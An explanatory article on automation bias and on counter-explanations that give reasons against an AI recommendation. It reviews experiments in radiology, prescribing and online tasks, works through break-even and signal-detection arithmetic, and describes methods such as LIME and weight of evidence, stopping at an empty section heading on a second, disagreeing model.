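# Explanations that give reasons not to rely on an AI recommendation

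## Automation bias and explanations that argue against the advice

A counter-explanation gives the user of a decision aid reasons why a particular recommendation might be wrong, whereas most explanations of AI output defend the recommendation. People often accept automated advice when it is wrong, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Researchers turned to counter-explanations because ordinary explanations have not reliably prevented this. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat automation bias as a critical problem for healthcare, law and public administration.

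Psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave the usual definition of automation bias, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's 2024 study of hiring algorithms). In other words, people rely on the automated suggestion instead of finding and weighing evidence themselves. This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion.

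*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested for errors of omission and commission in breast screening. Ten experienced readers from Britain's NHS screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. The median reader caught 71% of these alone and 39% with the AI. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal image on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so when they could see the AI's three false prompts. The unaided round always came first, so seeing the cases a second time may explain some of that improvement,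 but it can hardly explain why readers missed more cancers with the AI.

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the commission case, an experiment by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced when the suggestion was wrong. As the review also notes, the AI was simulated, so the figures show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice and can't be used as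 error rates in practice.

One person can make both errors within minutes. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing scenarios, each containing one dangerous prescription. The students missed the danger in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had told them beforehand that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Skipping the check does not explain all such errors, since Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the bad advice.

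### Counting good and bad reliance

Automation bias is a habit of mind, but experimenters mostly measure its effects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The table below uses invented figures for a person who makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an aid that is right 80 times.

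| | Advice right (80 decisions) | Advice wrong (20 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | 72 (appropriate reliance) | 12 (over-reliance) |
| Person rejects it | 8 (under-reliance) | 8 (appropriate reliance) |

The person accepts 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. Because the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so the person gets 72 + 8 = 80 decisions correct, the same number as if they had accepted every recommendation.

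An added message that makes the person more sceptical might lead them to accept wrong advice 6 times instead of 12 and right advice 64 times instead of 72. A researcher could truthfully report that the message halved over-reliance, but the number of correct decisions would fall from 80 to 78, because the person avoids six errors and rejects eight more good recommendations. Whether the message helps overall depends on how often the advice is right. If *w* is the drop in the acceptance rate for wrong advice (30 percentage points here), *r* is the drop for right advice (10 points) and *a* is the accuracy of the advice, the share of correct decisions changes by (1 − *a*)*w* − *ar*. This change is zero at the message's break-even accuracy, *a* = *w*/(*w* + *r*), which here is 30/40, or 75%. If the advice is more accurate than that, the message does harm. A message that lowers acceptance of right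 and wrong advice equally has a break-even accuracy of 50%, so it does harm whenever yes-or-no advice is right more than half the time.

Comparing experiments is harder than the table suggests, because researchers measure over-reliance in two main ways. Some count agreement on every item where the advice is wrong, as above. Others ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and count only the cases in which someone switches from a right answer to a wrong recommendation. Raees and Papangelis classify ten of their 22 experiments under the first method, ten under the second and two under a third.

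Suppose that on 8 of the same 20 wrong recommendations, the person would have made the same mistake alone and sticks to it. On the other 12, the person starts out right but switches to the wrong answer 4 times. The first method counts all 12 mistakes out of 20, or 60%. The second counts only the 4 switches out of 12, or 33%, for the same behaviour. The first figure includes mistakes that the advice did not cause, and researchers can't remove them without knowing the person's unaided answers. The second method excludes those mistakes but requires the person to answer before seeing the advice. That requirement is a form of cognitive forcing (an interface step meant to make people think before they accept advice), so it may change the behaviour being studied.

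AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a recent experiment that used both orders. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and shifted the AI's suggested category by one step in 30% of them. Readers who saw the AI's category first followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Readers who saw it after their own first reading abandoned a correct reading in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The two rates may not be directly comparable, because the second 180 appears to include altered cases that the reader had already got wrong unaided. Excluding those cases would raise the second rate.

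### What supporting explanations did

Supporting explanations give reasons for the AI's recommendation. The hope was that users would notice when the reasons made no sense and reject the advice only in those cases. Early experiments seemed to support this, since people did better when the AI's advice came with an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in that evidence. In the experiments it examined, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made them accept its advice more often also raised their scores. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working with the AI got 74.6% right, which was better than the 51.1% people got alone but worse than the 87.0% the AI got alone.

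They therefore ran a fairer test, with 1,626 participants and an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Each condition had about 100 people. The comparison group saw the recommendation and a confidence figure. Other groups also saw the words in the review that favoured the recommended answer or, for the law school questions, a short written argument for it.

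Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when the AI's recommendation came with only a confidence figure and 88% accurate when an explanation was added, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. On beer reviews and law school questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the average changed little. On book reviews, however, people shown explanations were about 5% more accurate on the AI's mistakes than people shown only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and participants may have grown wary because they learned after every item whether they had been right.

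The same experiment contains an early attempt at arguing against the advice. One group saw highlights for both answers. Another saw the second set only when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, which split the 50 items in the review tasks in half. The low-confidence half contained 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes, and participants agreed with the AI less often there. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and one likely reason is that the low-confidence half also contained 18 correct recommendations, each shown with a case against it. Participants who doubted a recommendation also had to find the right answer themselves, and on the four-option law school questions, rejecting a wrong answer left three other options.

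In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a new version of the negotiation game Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce errors from excessive reliance in either setting and sometimes increased them. They did shorten completion times and often raised overall accuracy, though these benefits varied considerably with context. This pattern could arise if explanations make people quicker to accept advice that is mostly right. Explanations may also fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes more effort than many people are willing to make, a possibility the next section discusses.

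Physicians reading chest X-rays behaved similarly in an experiment that RSNA reported. It compared local explanations, which concern the particular image, with global ones, which describe how the system works in general. When the AI was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. The local explanations mostly helped physicians accept good advice and did not protect them from bad advice.

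Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues applied the switching measure in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All saw an AI's recommendation, and 102 also saw a feature attribution, which scores how much each feature of the car pushed the model towards or away from its answer. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs to make the advice right only half the time. Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a right first answer to wrong advice about once on average, and from a wrong first answer to right advice 0.6 times.

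The researchers argue that explanations can indirectly lead people to accept wrong advice. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switching to wrong advice. Directly, however, transparency was associated with fewer such switches. The first step is the weakest, because having an explanation correlated only 0.105 with switching to wrong advice, which chance could easily produce in a sample of 200. The researchers assigned explanations at random but measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire, so the rest of the chain is correlational. Transparency's total association with switching was almost the same for wrong advice (0.173) as for right advice (0.174), which looks like greater acceptance of both.

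The Milan mammography experiment offers limited evidence that supporting explanations do not always make over-reliance worse. When radiologists also saw heat maps of the image regions behind the AI's output, the share of wrong suggestions they followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% with the AI first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% with the AI second. However, the experiment had only six readers, and the heat maps always came in the last of three sessions. The researchers had also altered the suggested category by hand, so if the maps still reflected the model's original output, they may have exposed a mismatch that a genuine error would not show.

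### Five messages for one recommendation

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a decision aid recommends treating her for pneumonia. The recommendation could come with any of these messages.

| Type of message | Wording |
|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | She has a cough, a temperature of 37.9 °C and shadowing at the base of the right lung, all of which fit pneumonia. |
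| Confidence figure | Probability of pneumonia: 78%. |
| General warning | This system makes mistakes. Check its recommendations before acting on them. |
| Counter-explanation | Pneumonia may be wrong here. Her ankles are swollen, she has had to sleep upright for a week and her white cell count is normal. Heart failure would fit these findings better. |
| Two-sided explanation | For pneumonia: cough, temperature of 37.9 °C, shadowing at the base of the right lung. Against: swollen ankles, a week of sleeping upright, normal white cell count. |

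The confidence figure shows how much doubt there is but not the reasons for it. The general warning is the same for every patient, so it cannot help a doctor tell bad recommendations from good ones. The students in the prescribing experiment received this kind of warning and still made errors, but the experiment had no group without a warning, so we cannot tell whether the warning prevented some errors. A counter-explanation gives the doctor specific things to check in this patient and a diagnosis she may not have considered.

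A counter-explanation needs a recommendation to argue against, so it does little to prevent omission errors like the unmarked cancers, unless the designers treat "nothing found" as a recommendation too. It's also possible to write one for almost any advice, including good advice. Elderly patients with pneumonia often have swollen ankles as well, so a counter-explanation could cite the ankles against a correct diagnosis. If every recommendation in the table of 100 decisions came with a counter-explanation, 80 would argue against right advice and 20 against wrong advice. Whether people then decide better depends on whether they find the reasons weaker in the 80 cases than in the 20.

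Researchers have no settled names for these messages, and "contrastive explanation" is the most confusing term. In its older sense, it explains why the system chose one option over another, for example pneumonia rather than heart failure because the patient has a cough and a raised temperature. Such an explanation mentions the alternative only to reject it, so it defends the advice. Some researchers, notably in work on fact-checking, use the same term for a case for and a case against shown together, which the table calls a two-sided explanation. Matschak and colleagues recommend "contrastive explanations" as a safeguard for users who shift responsibility onto the AI, but they don't define the term. A designer who followed the older sense would give those users another reason to accept the advice.

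## Why reasons against should help: psychological theory and early experiments

Psychologists were asking people for reasons against their own answers long before software gave advice on pneumonia or mammograms. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to explain overconfidence. Earlier work had found that when people call an answer certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people search their memory for evidence that fits the answer they already favour, then base their confidence mostly on that evidence. If so, asking people for a reason against their answer should make their confidence more realistic, while asking for a reason in favour should change nothing, because they have already thought of one.

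### Reasons against one's own answer

In their first experiment, 68 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. On ten ordinary questions, they were right 62.9% of the time and 72.0% confident on average. Before answering ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against both options. They were then right 66.9% of the time and 69.7% confident, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8.

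In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer first and then wrote down the best reason for it, the best reason against it or one of each. This is closer to the position of someone who receives AI advice, who also starts with an answer. Koriat and colleagues scored calibration as the average squared difference between people's stated confidence and how often they were right at that level of confidence, so a lower score is better. Writing a reason against the answer improved the score from 0.015 to 0.009, while writing a reason for it had almost no effect.

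The score of the group that wrote one reason for and one reason against improved from 0.012 to 0.006. This change was not statistically significant, and the researchers treated it as a failure. They noticed that this group's reasons against often merely qualified the reasons for. Another 44 people who wrote both reasons before choosing an answer did not improve either. Still, the score fell by the same amount in the group that wrote only a reason against as in the group that wrote both, so this is weak evidence that a supporting reason cancels the benefit of a contrary one.

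People found it hard to produce reasons against their answers. Eleven of the 66 people asked for one wrote mostly supporting reasons instead. A system that supplies the reasons removes that difficulty. However, participants in the first 1980 experiment also rated the strength of each reason, and their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the first reason they gave against the chosen answer (a correlation of −0.02), while it rose with the strength of the first reason for it (0.66). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to list contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of. Users of counter-explanations have the harder task of changing their minds when the reason against the advice is strong and keeping to the advice when it is weak.

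*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this kind of exercise in two experiments with 150 participants. One examined how people interpret new evidence on social issues in favour of what they already believe, and the other how they test an impression of someone's personality in ways that confirm it. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, while others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods corrected the bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The instruction to be fair resembles a general warning, whereas the altered materials resemble a counter-explanation, because someone else has raised the alternative.

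An AI recommendation may also act as an anchor, a value that pulls people's later estimates towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) assume that an anchor works by bringing to mind knowledge consistent with it. Arguments against the anchor should then bring other knowledge to mind and weaken the pull. They tested this on experts in a real-world setting, and those who listed arguments against the anchor were less influenced by it.

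Results from legal disputes are mixed. Students who take one side in a mock lawsuit tend to overestimate the strength of their case after half an hour of preparation, and then fail to settle. Linda Babcock and colleagues found in 1997 that writing down the weaknesses of their own case eliminated both problems. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues had some practising lawyers come up with reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, but this did not improve the calibration of the lawyers' forecasts.

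### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

In all these experiments except one version of Lord's, people produced the contrary reasons themselves. A counter-explanation is given to them, so research on dissent in groups may be more relevant. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a majority's power comes from its unanimity. She argues that a single challenge frees people from that power, even when the challenger is wrong. If AI advice influences people in a similar way, a mistaken counter-explanation could still help by getting them to think for themselves.

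Nemeth's experiments suggest, however, that it matters whether the challenger is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one about a compensation case. Each participant learned that two other people shared her preference for a low award. A third person either agreed too, sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters wrote all the arguments in advance and gave the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate identical ones. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly had thoughts that supported their original view, while sincere dissent prompted more thinking in new directions.

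In a 2001 follow-up, Nemeth's group counted and rated the solutions that participants proposed. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate held the assigned position, some knew that the advocate did not, and some knew nothing about the advocate's own opinion. Sincere dissenters stimulated better results than all three kinds of advocate, even the one who believed the assigned position, so being assigned the role seems to weaken the challenge.

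Software that argues against every recommendation resembles an assigned devil's advocate, a role that later experimenters gave to large language models. A dissenting explanation from a second model that reached a different answer is closer to sincere dissent. Nemeth's experiments involved only human challengers, so it is uncertain whether users care about this difference when the challenger is a machine. The experiments also measured the quantity and quality of people's thinking, and someone who thinks broadly about a case can still reject good advice.

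Businesses have also used dialectical inquiry, a form of organised dissent in which a group debates a plan and a full counter-plan, whereas a devil's advocate only criticises the plan. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, assigned each of 25 groups one of these two methods for a complex planning task. The groups with devil's advocates based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to plan. No group worked without organised dissent, so the experiment can't show whether either method is better than ordinary discussion.

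### The effort of checking

A good reason against the advice can help only if the person considers it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer or work on the task, by solving it alone or checking the answer. People weigh the effort of that work against the value of getting the task right, though not necessarily consciously. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking take much less effort. It will not do this when the task is already easy, or when following the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem. The researchers think this may be why written arguments did not help with the law school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

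They tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was the path it had supposedly taken, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Highlighting the path on the maze made no clear difference to over-reliance when the maze was 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In 50 × 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Writing the same path as a list of moves ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance at any size.

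In an exploratory study with the largest mazes, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers, though each faced only three. Among 114 participants, over-reliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In the last study, researchers measured how much people valued explanations and found that they valued them most where explanations saved them effort. Participants chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the AI's recommendation for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find the point where people valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more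 for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one.

The blue path is in effect a counter-explanation, because it shows where a particular recommendation goes wrong. It is an unusually good one because it appears only when the AI is wrong, and anyone can confirm the fault at a glance. A doctor who reads that a patient's swollen ankles suggest heart failure can check the ankles just as quickly, but still won't know whether the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia is wrong.

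Designers can also change the balance of effort by making the advice harder to accept without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing, in which people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it. Cognitive forcing came from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. Later experimenters imposed pauses only when users had high trust in the AI.

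The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
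| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost to wrong advice. Accuracy over all meals barely changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Participants also found the forced designs more complex. On the stricter test of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong, while others went from 3% to 6%, a change that chance could explain. None of these designs gave people reasons against the advice, so the results show the effect of extra thought without such reasons.

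### How reasons against can backfire

When people try to think of reasons, they also notice how easily the reasons come to mind. Someone who struggles to find objections may conclude that there are few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been predictable once we know how it turned out. In two studies, participants listed either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two found it easy and showed no significant hindsight bias. Those who listed ten found it hard and showed more bias.

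A second pair of experiments, in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, separated the feeling of difficulty from the number of thoughts. Some participants contracted their brow muscles, as people do when they concentrate, while they considered other outcomes. They rated the known outcome as more likely than the other participants did. Frowning adds no information about the event, so the sense of effort itself seems to have affected their judgement.

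These findings matter most for interfaces that ask users to think of their own objections, which should probably ask for only one or two. Users who read a ready-made counter-explanation don't have to search for reasons, but a weak one may also make them more confident in the recommendation. If the strongest objection to a diagnosis is that the patient is slightly younger than average, a doctor may well accept the diagnosis more confidently. That is reasonable if the system usually finds the flaws in bad advice, but not if it often misses them.

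Explaining why an aid might err appears to have backfired more directly in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they were told why it might err. That explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

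However, the explanation told people why the aid might make mistakes in general, not why its answer on a particular slide might be wrong, so it was not a counter-explanation. Knowing the cause of a mistake can make it look like an exception rather than a sign that the whole device is faulty. That helps people who would otherwise reject good advice from a reliable aid, but harms people whose aid is unreliable. The findings of Dzindolet and colleagues therefore give little reason to expect that an objection to one recommendation will make people accept that recommendation. They do raise a concern about later recommendations, because users who regularly read about a system's possible mistakes may come to trust the system more as a whole.

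### Calculating the break-even accuracy

Even if counter-explanations work as intended on wrong advice, they may cost too much on right advice. The formula in the previous section applies only to yes-or-no questions. A more general version counts correct decisions directly. Suppose the advice is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, the counter-explanation raises the share of correct decisions by *g*, and when it is right, the counter-explanation lowers that share by *l*. The net change is

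(1 − *a*)*g* − *al*.

This is zero when *g* = *a*(*g* + *l*), so the break-even accuracy is *g*/(*g* + *l*). The net effect is positive only when the gain on wrong advice is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the loss on right advice. That means more than 4 times the loss for an aid that is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time.

Suppose a counter-explanation makes doctors reject wrong diagnoses 30 percentage points more often, but they find the right diagnosis in only half of those extra cases. Then *g* is 15 points. If they also reject right diagnoses 10 points more often, *l* is 10 points and the break-even accuracy is 15/25, or 60%. If the aid is right for 800 of 1,000 patients, the doctors get 30 more diagnoses right among the 200 patients for whom it is wrong, and 80 fewer among the other 800. A counter-explanation that also suggests the right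 alternative would do better, because more of the doctors who reject a wrong diagnosis would find the right one.

The break-even accuracy can be roughly estimated from the meal experiment. When the AI was wrong, which was a quarter of the time, forcing raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient by 19 points. Since the overall share rose by only one point, it must have fallen by about 5 points when the AI was right. That gives a break-even accuracy of 19/24, or about 79%, slightly above the AI's actual accuracy of 75%. On the stricter test, which also required the best replacement, the gain was 6 points and the implied loss was 4.7, so the break-even accuracy was only 56%. These estimates come from rounded averages and could easily be off by several points. Still, the same design can look mildly helpful or mildly harmful depending on what counts as a correct decision.

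Designers can change the message's net effect by choosing when to show it. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time overall but only 72% of the time on the low-confidence half. A message with a break-even accuracy of 75% would do harm if shown on every review but help if shown only on that half. However, *g* may shrink as an aid improves, because the remaining errors may be the ones people find hardest to spot.

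So far every mistake has counted equally. Suppose instead that an aid recommends which patients with chest pain can go home, and that 95% of these recommendations are right. A counter-explanation raises the share of wrong recommendations that doctors overrule by 30 percentage points, and the share of right ones by 10. Out of 1,000 recommendations, doctors would keep in hospital 15 more of the 50 patients who need to stay and 95 more of the 950 who don't. The counter-explanation causes far more mistakes than it prevents. But if sending a sick patient home is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary stay, the counter-explanation is worthwhile when 15*k* is greater than 95, or *k* is above about 6.3. The break-even accuracy becomes *kg*/(*kg* + *l*), and if *k* is 20, it rises from 75% to 98%.

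### Caution and discrimination

A designer can use the break-even formula to work out whether a message helps overall, but not why. Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons. In this model, each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion, and the user rejects any that arouses more than a certain amount. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some right ones arouse more than some wrong ones. A message can make users more cautious by lowering the threshold for rejection, so that they reject more right and wrong advice alike. It can also improve their discrimination by making wrong advice look more suspicious relative to right advice.

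The standard measure of discrimination is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects and *F* is the share of right advice rejected. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A *d*′ of zero means that the user can't tell right advice from wrong. The table below applies this measure to the invented person in the previous section, who received 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations. It assumes that suspicion of right advice and suspicion of wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width.

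| | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | *d*′ | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 8 | 8 | 1.03 | 80 |
| Message that only adds caution | 14 | 24.6 | 1.03 | 69.4 |
| Message in the earlier example | 14 | 16 | 1.37 | 78 |
| Same discrimination, best threshold | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.37 | 83.8 |

The table shows that the message in the earlier example improved discrimination but did harm because it also made the person too cautious for advice that is usually right. When 80% of recommendations are right, it makes sense to reject one only if the signs of trouble are at least four times as likely to accompany wrong advice as right advice. Someone who kept the improved discrimination and applied that rule would get almost 84 decisions right, the best result. They would also accept more wrong advice than with no message, so this result would look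 like a failure in an experiment that measured only over-reliance. If accepting wrong advice is a worse mistake than rejecting right advice, the best threshold is lower and more caution is justified.

By this measure, cognitive forcing seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, as well as making them more cautious. In the meal experiment, people rejected wrong advice 36% of the time without forcing and 52% with it. The rounded averages imply that they rejected right advice about 28% of the time without forcing and 33% with it. That would raise *d*′ from about 0.2 to 0.5, though small errors in those averages would change both numbers. The evidence from people's own reasons is less clear. In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, a score for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones doubled from 0.009 to 0.018 when people listed reasons, but this could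 have been chance. The fall in overconfidence was more certain, but people can become less overconfident simply by being less confident about everything.

A general warning can help people tell right advice from wrong only by getting them to look harder at each case. A counter-explanation can help directly if its reasons against the advice are more convincing when the advice is wrong than when it is right. Whether they are depends largely on how the system produces them.

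## How reasons against a recommendation are generated

Bayes' rule shows how much an objection should raise a user's suspicion. Suppose an aid is wrong 20% of the time, so the odds that a given recommendation is wrong are 1 to 4. If the system objects to 60% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones, an objection multiplies those odds by 60/15, or 4, and the chance of error rises to 50%. If the system objects to every recommendation, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20%.

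| Method | Input | Output | What the reason is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A case and a model | Parts of the case that pushed the model away from its answer | What the model counted against its answer |
| Weight of evidence | A case, a possible answer and the frequency of each finding with and without it | A score for each finding, for or against | How far each finding should shift the odds, if the frequencies are right |
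| Dissenting explanation | A case on which two models disagree | The second model's answer and its explanation | That another model of the same problem reaches a different answer |
| Counterfactual explanation | A case and a model | A small change that would alter the answer | Which facts the answer depends on, and how narrowly |
| LLM prompt | A question and an answer to attack | A short written argument | That an argument against the answer exists |
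| Known weak spot | A case and a record of past errors | A statement that the case belongs to an error-prone group | How often the system fails on similar cases |

### Opposing evidence inside one model

A classifier usually combines features that favour its answer with features that count against it, so the simplest objection is a list of the opposing features. LIME, a common feature-attribution method, can find these features for a text classifier. It makes many copies of a text with some words deleted, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear formula that gives each word a weight and roughly predicts how the deletions change the output. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, applied LIME to a model that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive, and kept the 15 words with the largest effects. Positive weights favour "genuine" and negative weights favour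 "deceptive", so when the model calls a review genuine, the words with negative weights are the reasons against its answer.

These words show what the model counted against its answer, which may not be what is wrong with the answer. If the model has learned to treat a word as a sign of honesty when it is a sign of deception, the explanation will also present that word as a sign of honesty. LIME's formula is also only an approximation, and Reingold and colleagues cite research in which different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

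Weight of evidence is easier to interpret. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define it for a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x* as

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)] = log [*P*(*h* | *x*) / *P*(not *h* | *x*)] − log [*P*(*h*) / *P*(not *h*)].

The middle expression compares how common the finding is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. This equals the expression on the right, which is how much the finding changes the log-odds of the hypothesis. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. LIME works from the model's final probability, which also reflects how common the condition is, whereas weight of evidence keeps that separate.

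The table below applies the formula to the woman with suspected pneumonia from the first section, using invented frequencies and natural logarithms.

| Finding | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 80% | 40% | +0.69 |
| Raised temperature | 60% | 20% | +1.10 |
| Shadowing on the lung | 75% | 15% | +1.61 |
| Swollen ankles | 20% | 40% | −0.69 |
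| Sleeping upright | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |
| Normal white cell count | 42% | 60% | −0.36 |

The weights add up to 1.25. If half of such patients have pneumonia, the starting log-odds are zero, so the final odds are *e*^1.25, or 3.5 to 1. That is a probability of 78%, the confidence figure in the earlier example. The three rows with negative weights are the counter-explanation.

Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the patient has pneumonia. Le and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, which sorts houses into three price bands. The assumption is doubtful here because heart failure causes both swollen ankles and trouble breathing when lying flat. Counting them separately probably overstates the case against pneumonia.

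Le and colleagues also let the user adjust each weight for importance. For example, a clinician can ignore dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion even if the model gives it a large weight. If our doctor knows that the patient's ankles have been swollen for years, she can drop the row for swollen ankles, which raises the probability of pneumonia to 88%.

A doctor can learn little from the opposing findings alone about whether the recommendation is wrong. In the example, they add up to −2.15, against +3.40 for the supporting ones. Another patient could have the same three opposing findings and supporting evidence worth +6, which would make pneumonia 98% likely. A doctor who saw only the opposing findings would read the same message for both patients. All the model's information about the chance of error is in the total, which a confidence figure already conveys. The separate findings are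 still useful as things to check.

The method also works on images. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) replaced the last layer of a skin-lesion classifier with a weight-of-evidence calculation over a few visual concepts. With eight concepts, its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 80.6, compared with 80.3 for the original network, though the test set had only 140 images. The eight concepts came from the network and had no names, so the user saw "Feature 3" with example images. A version with 12 named concepts, such as irregular streaks, scored 79.5.

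### A second model that disagrees

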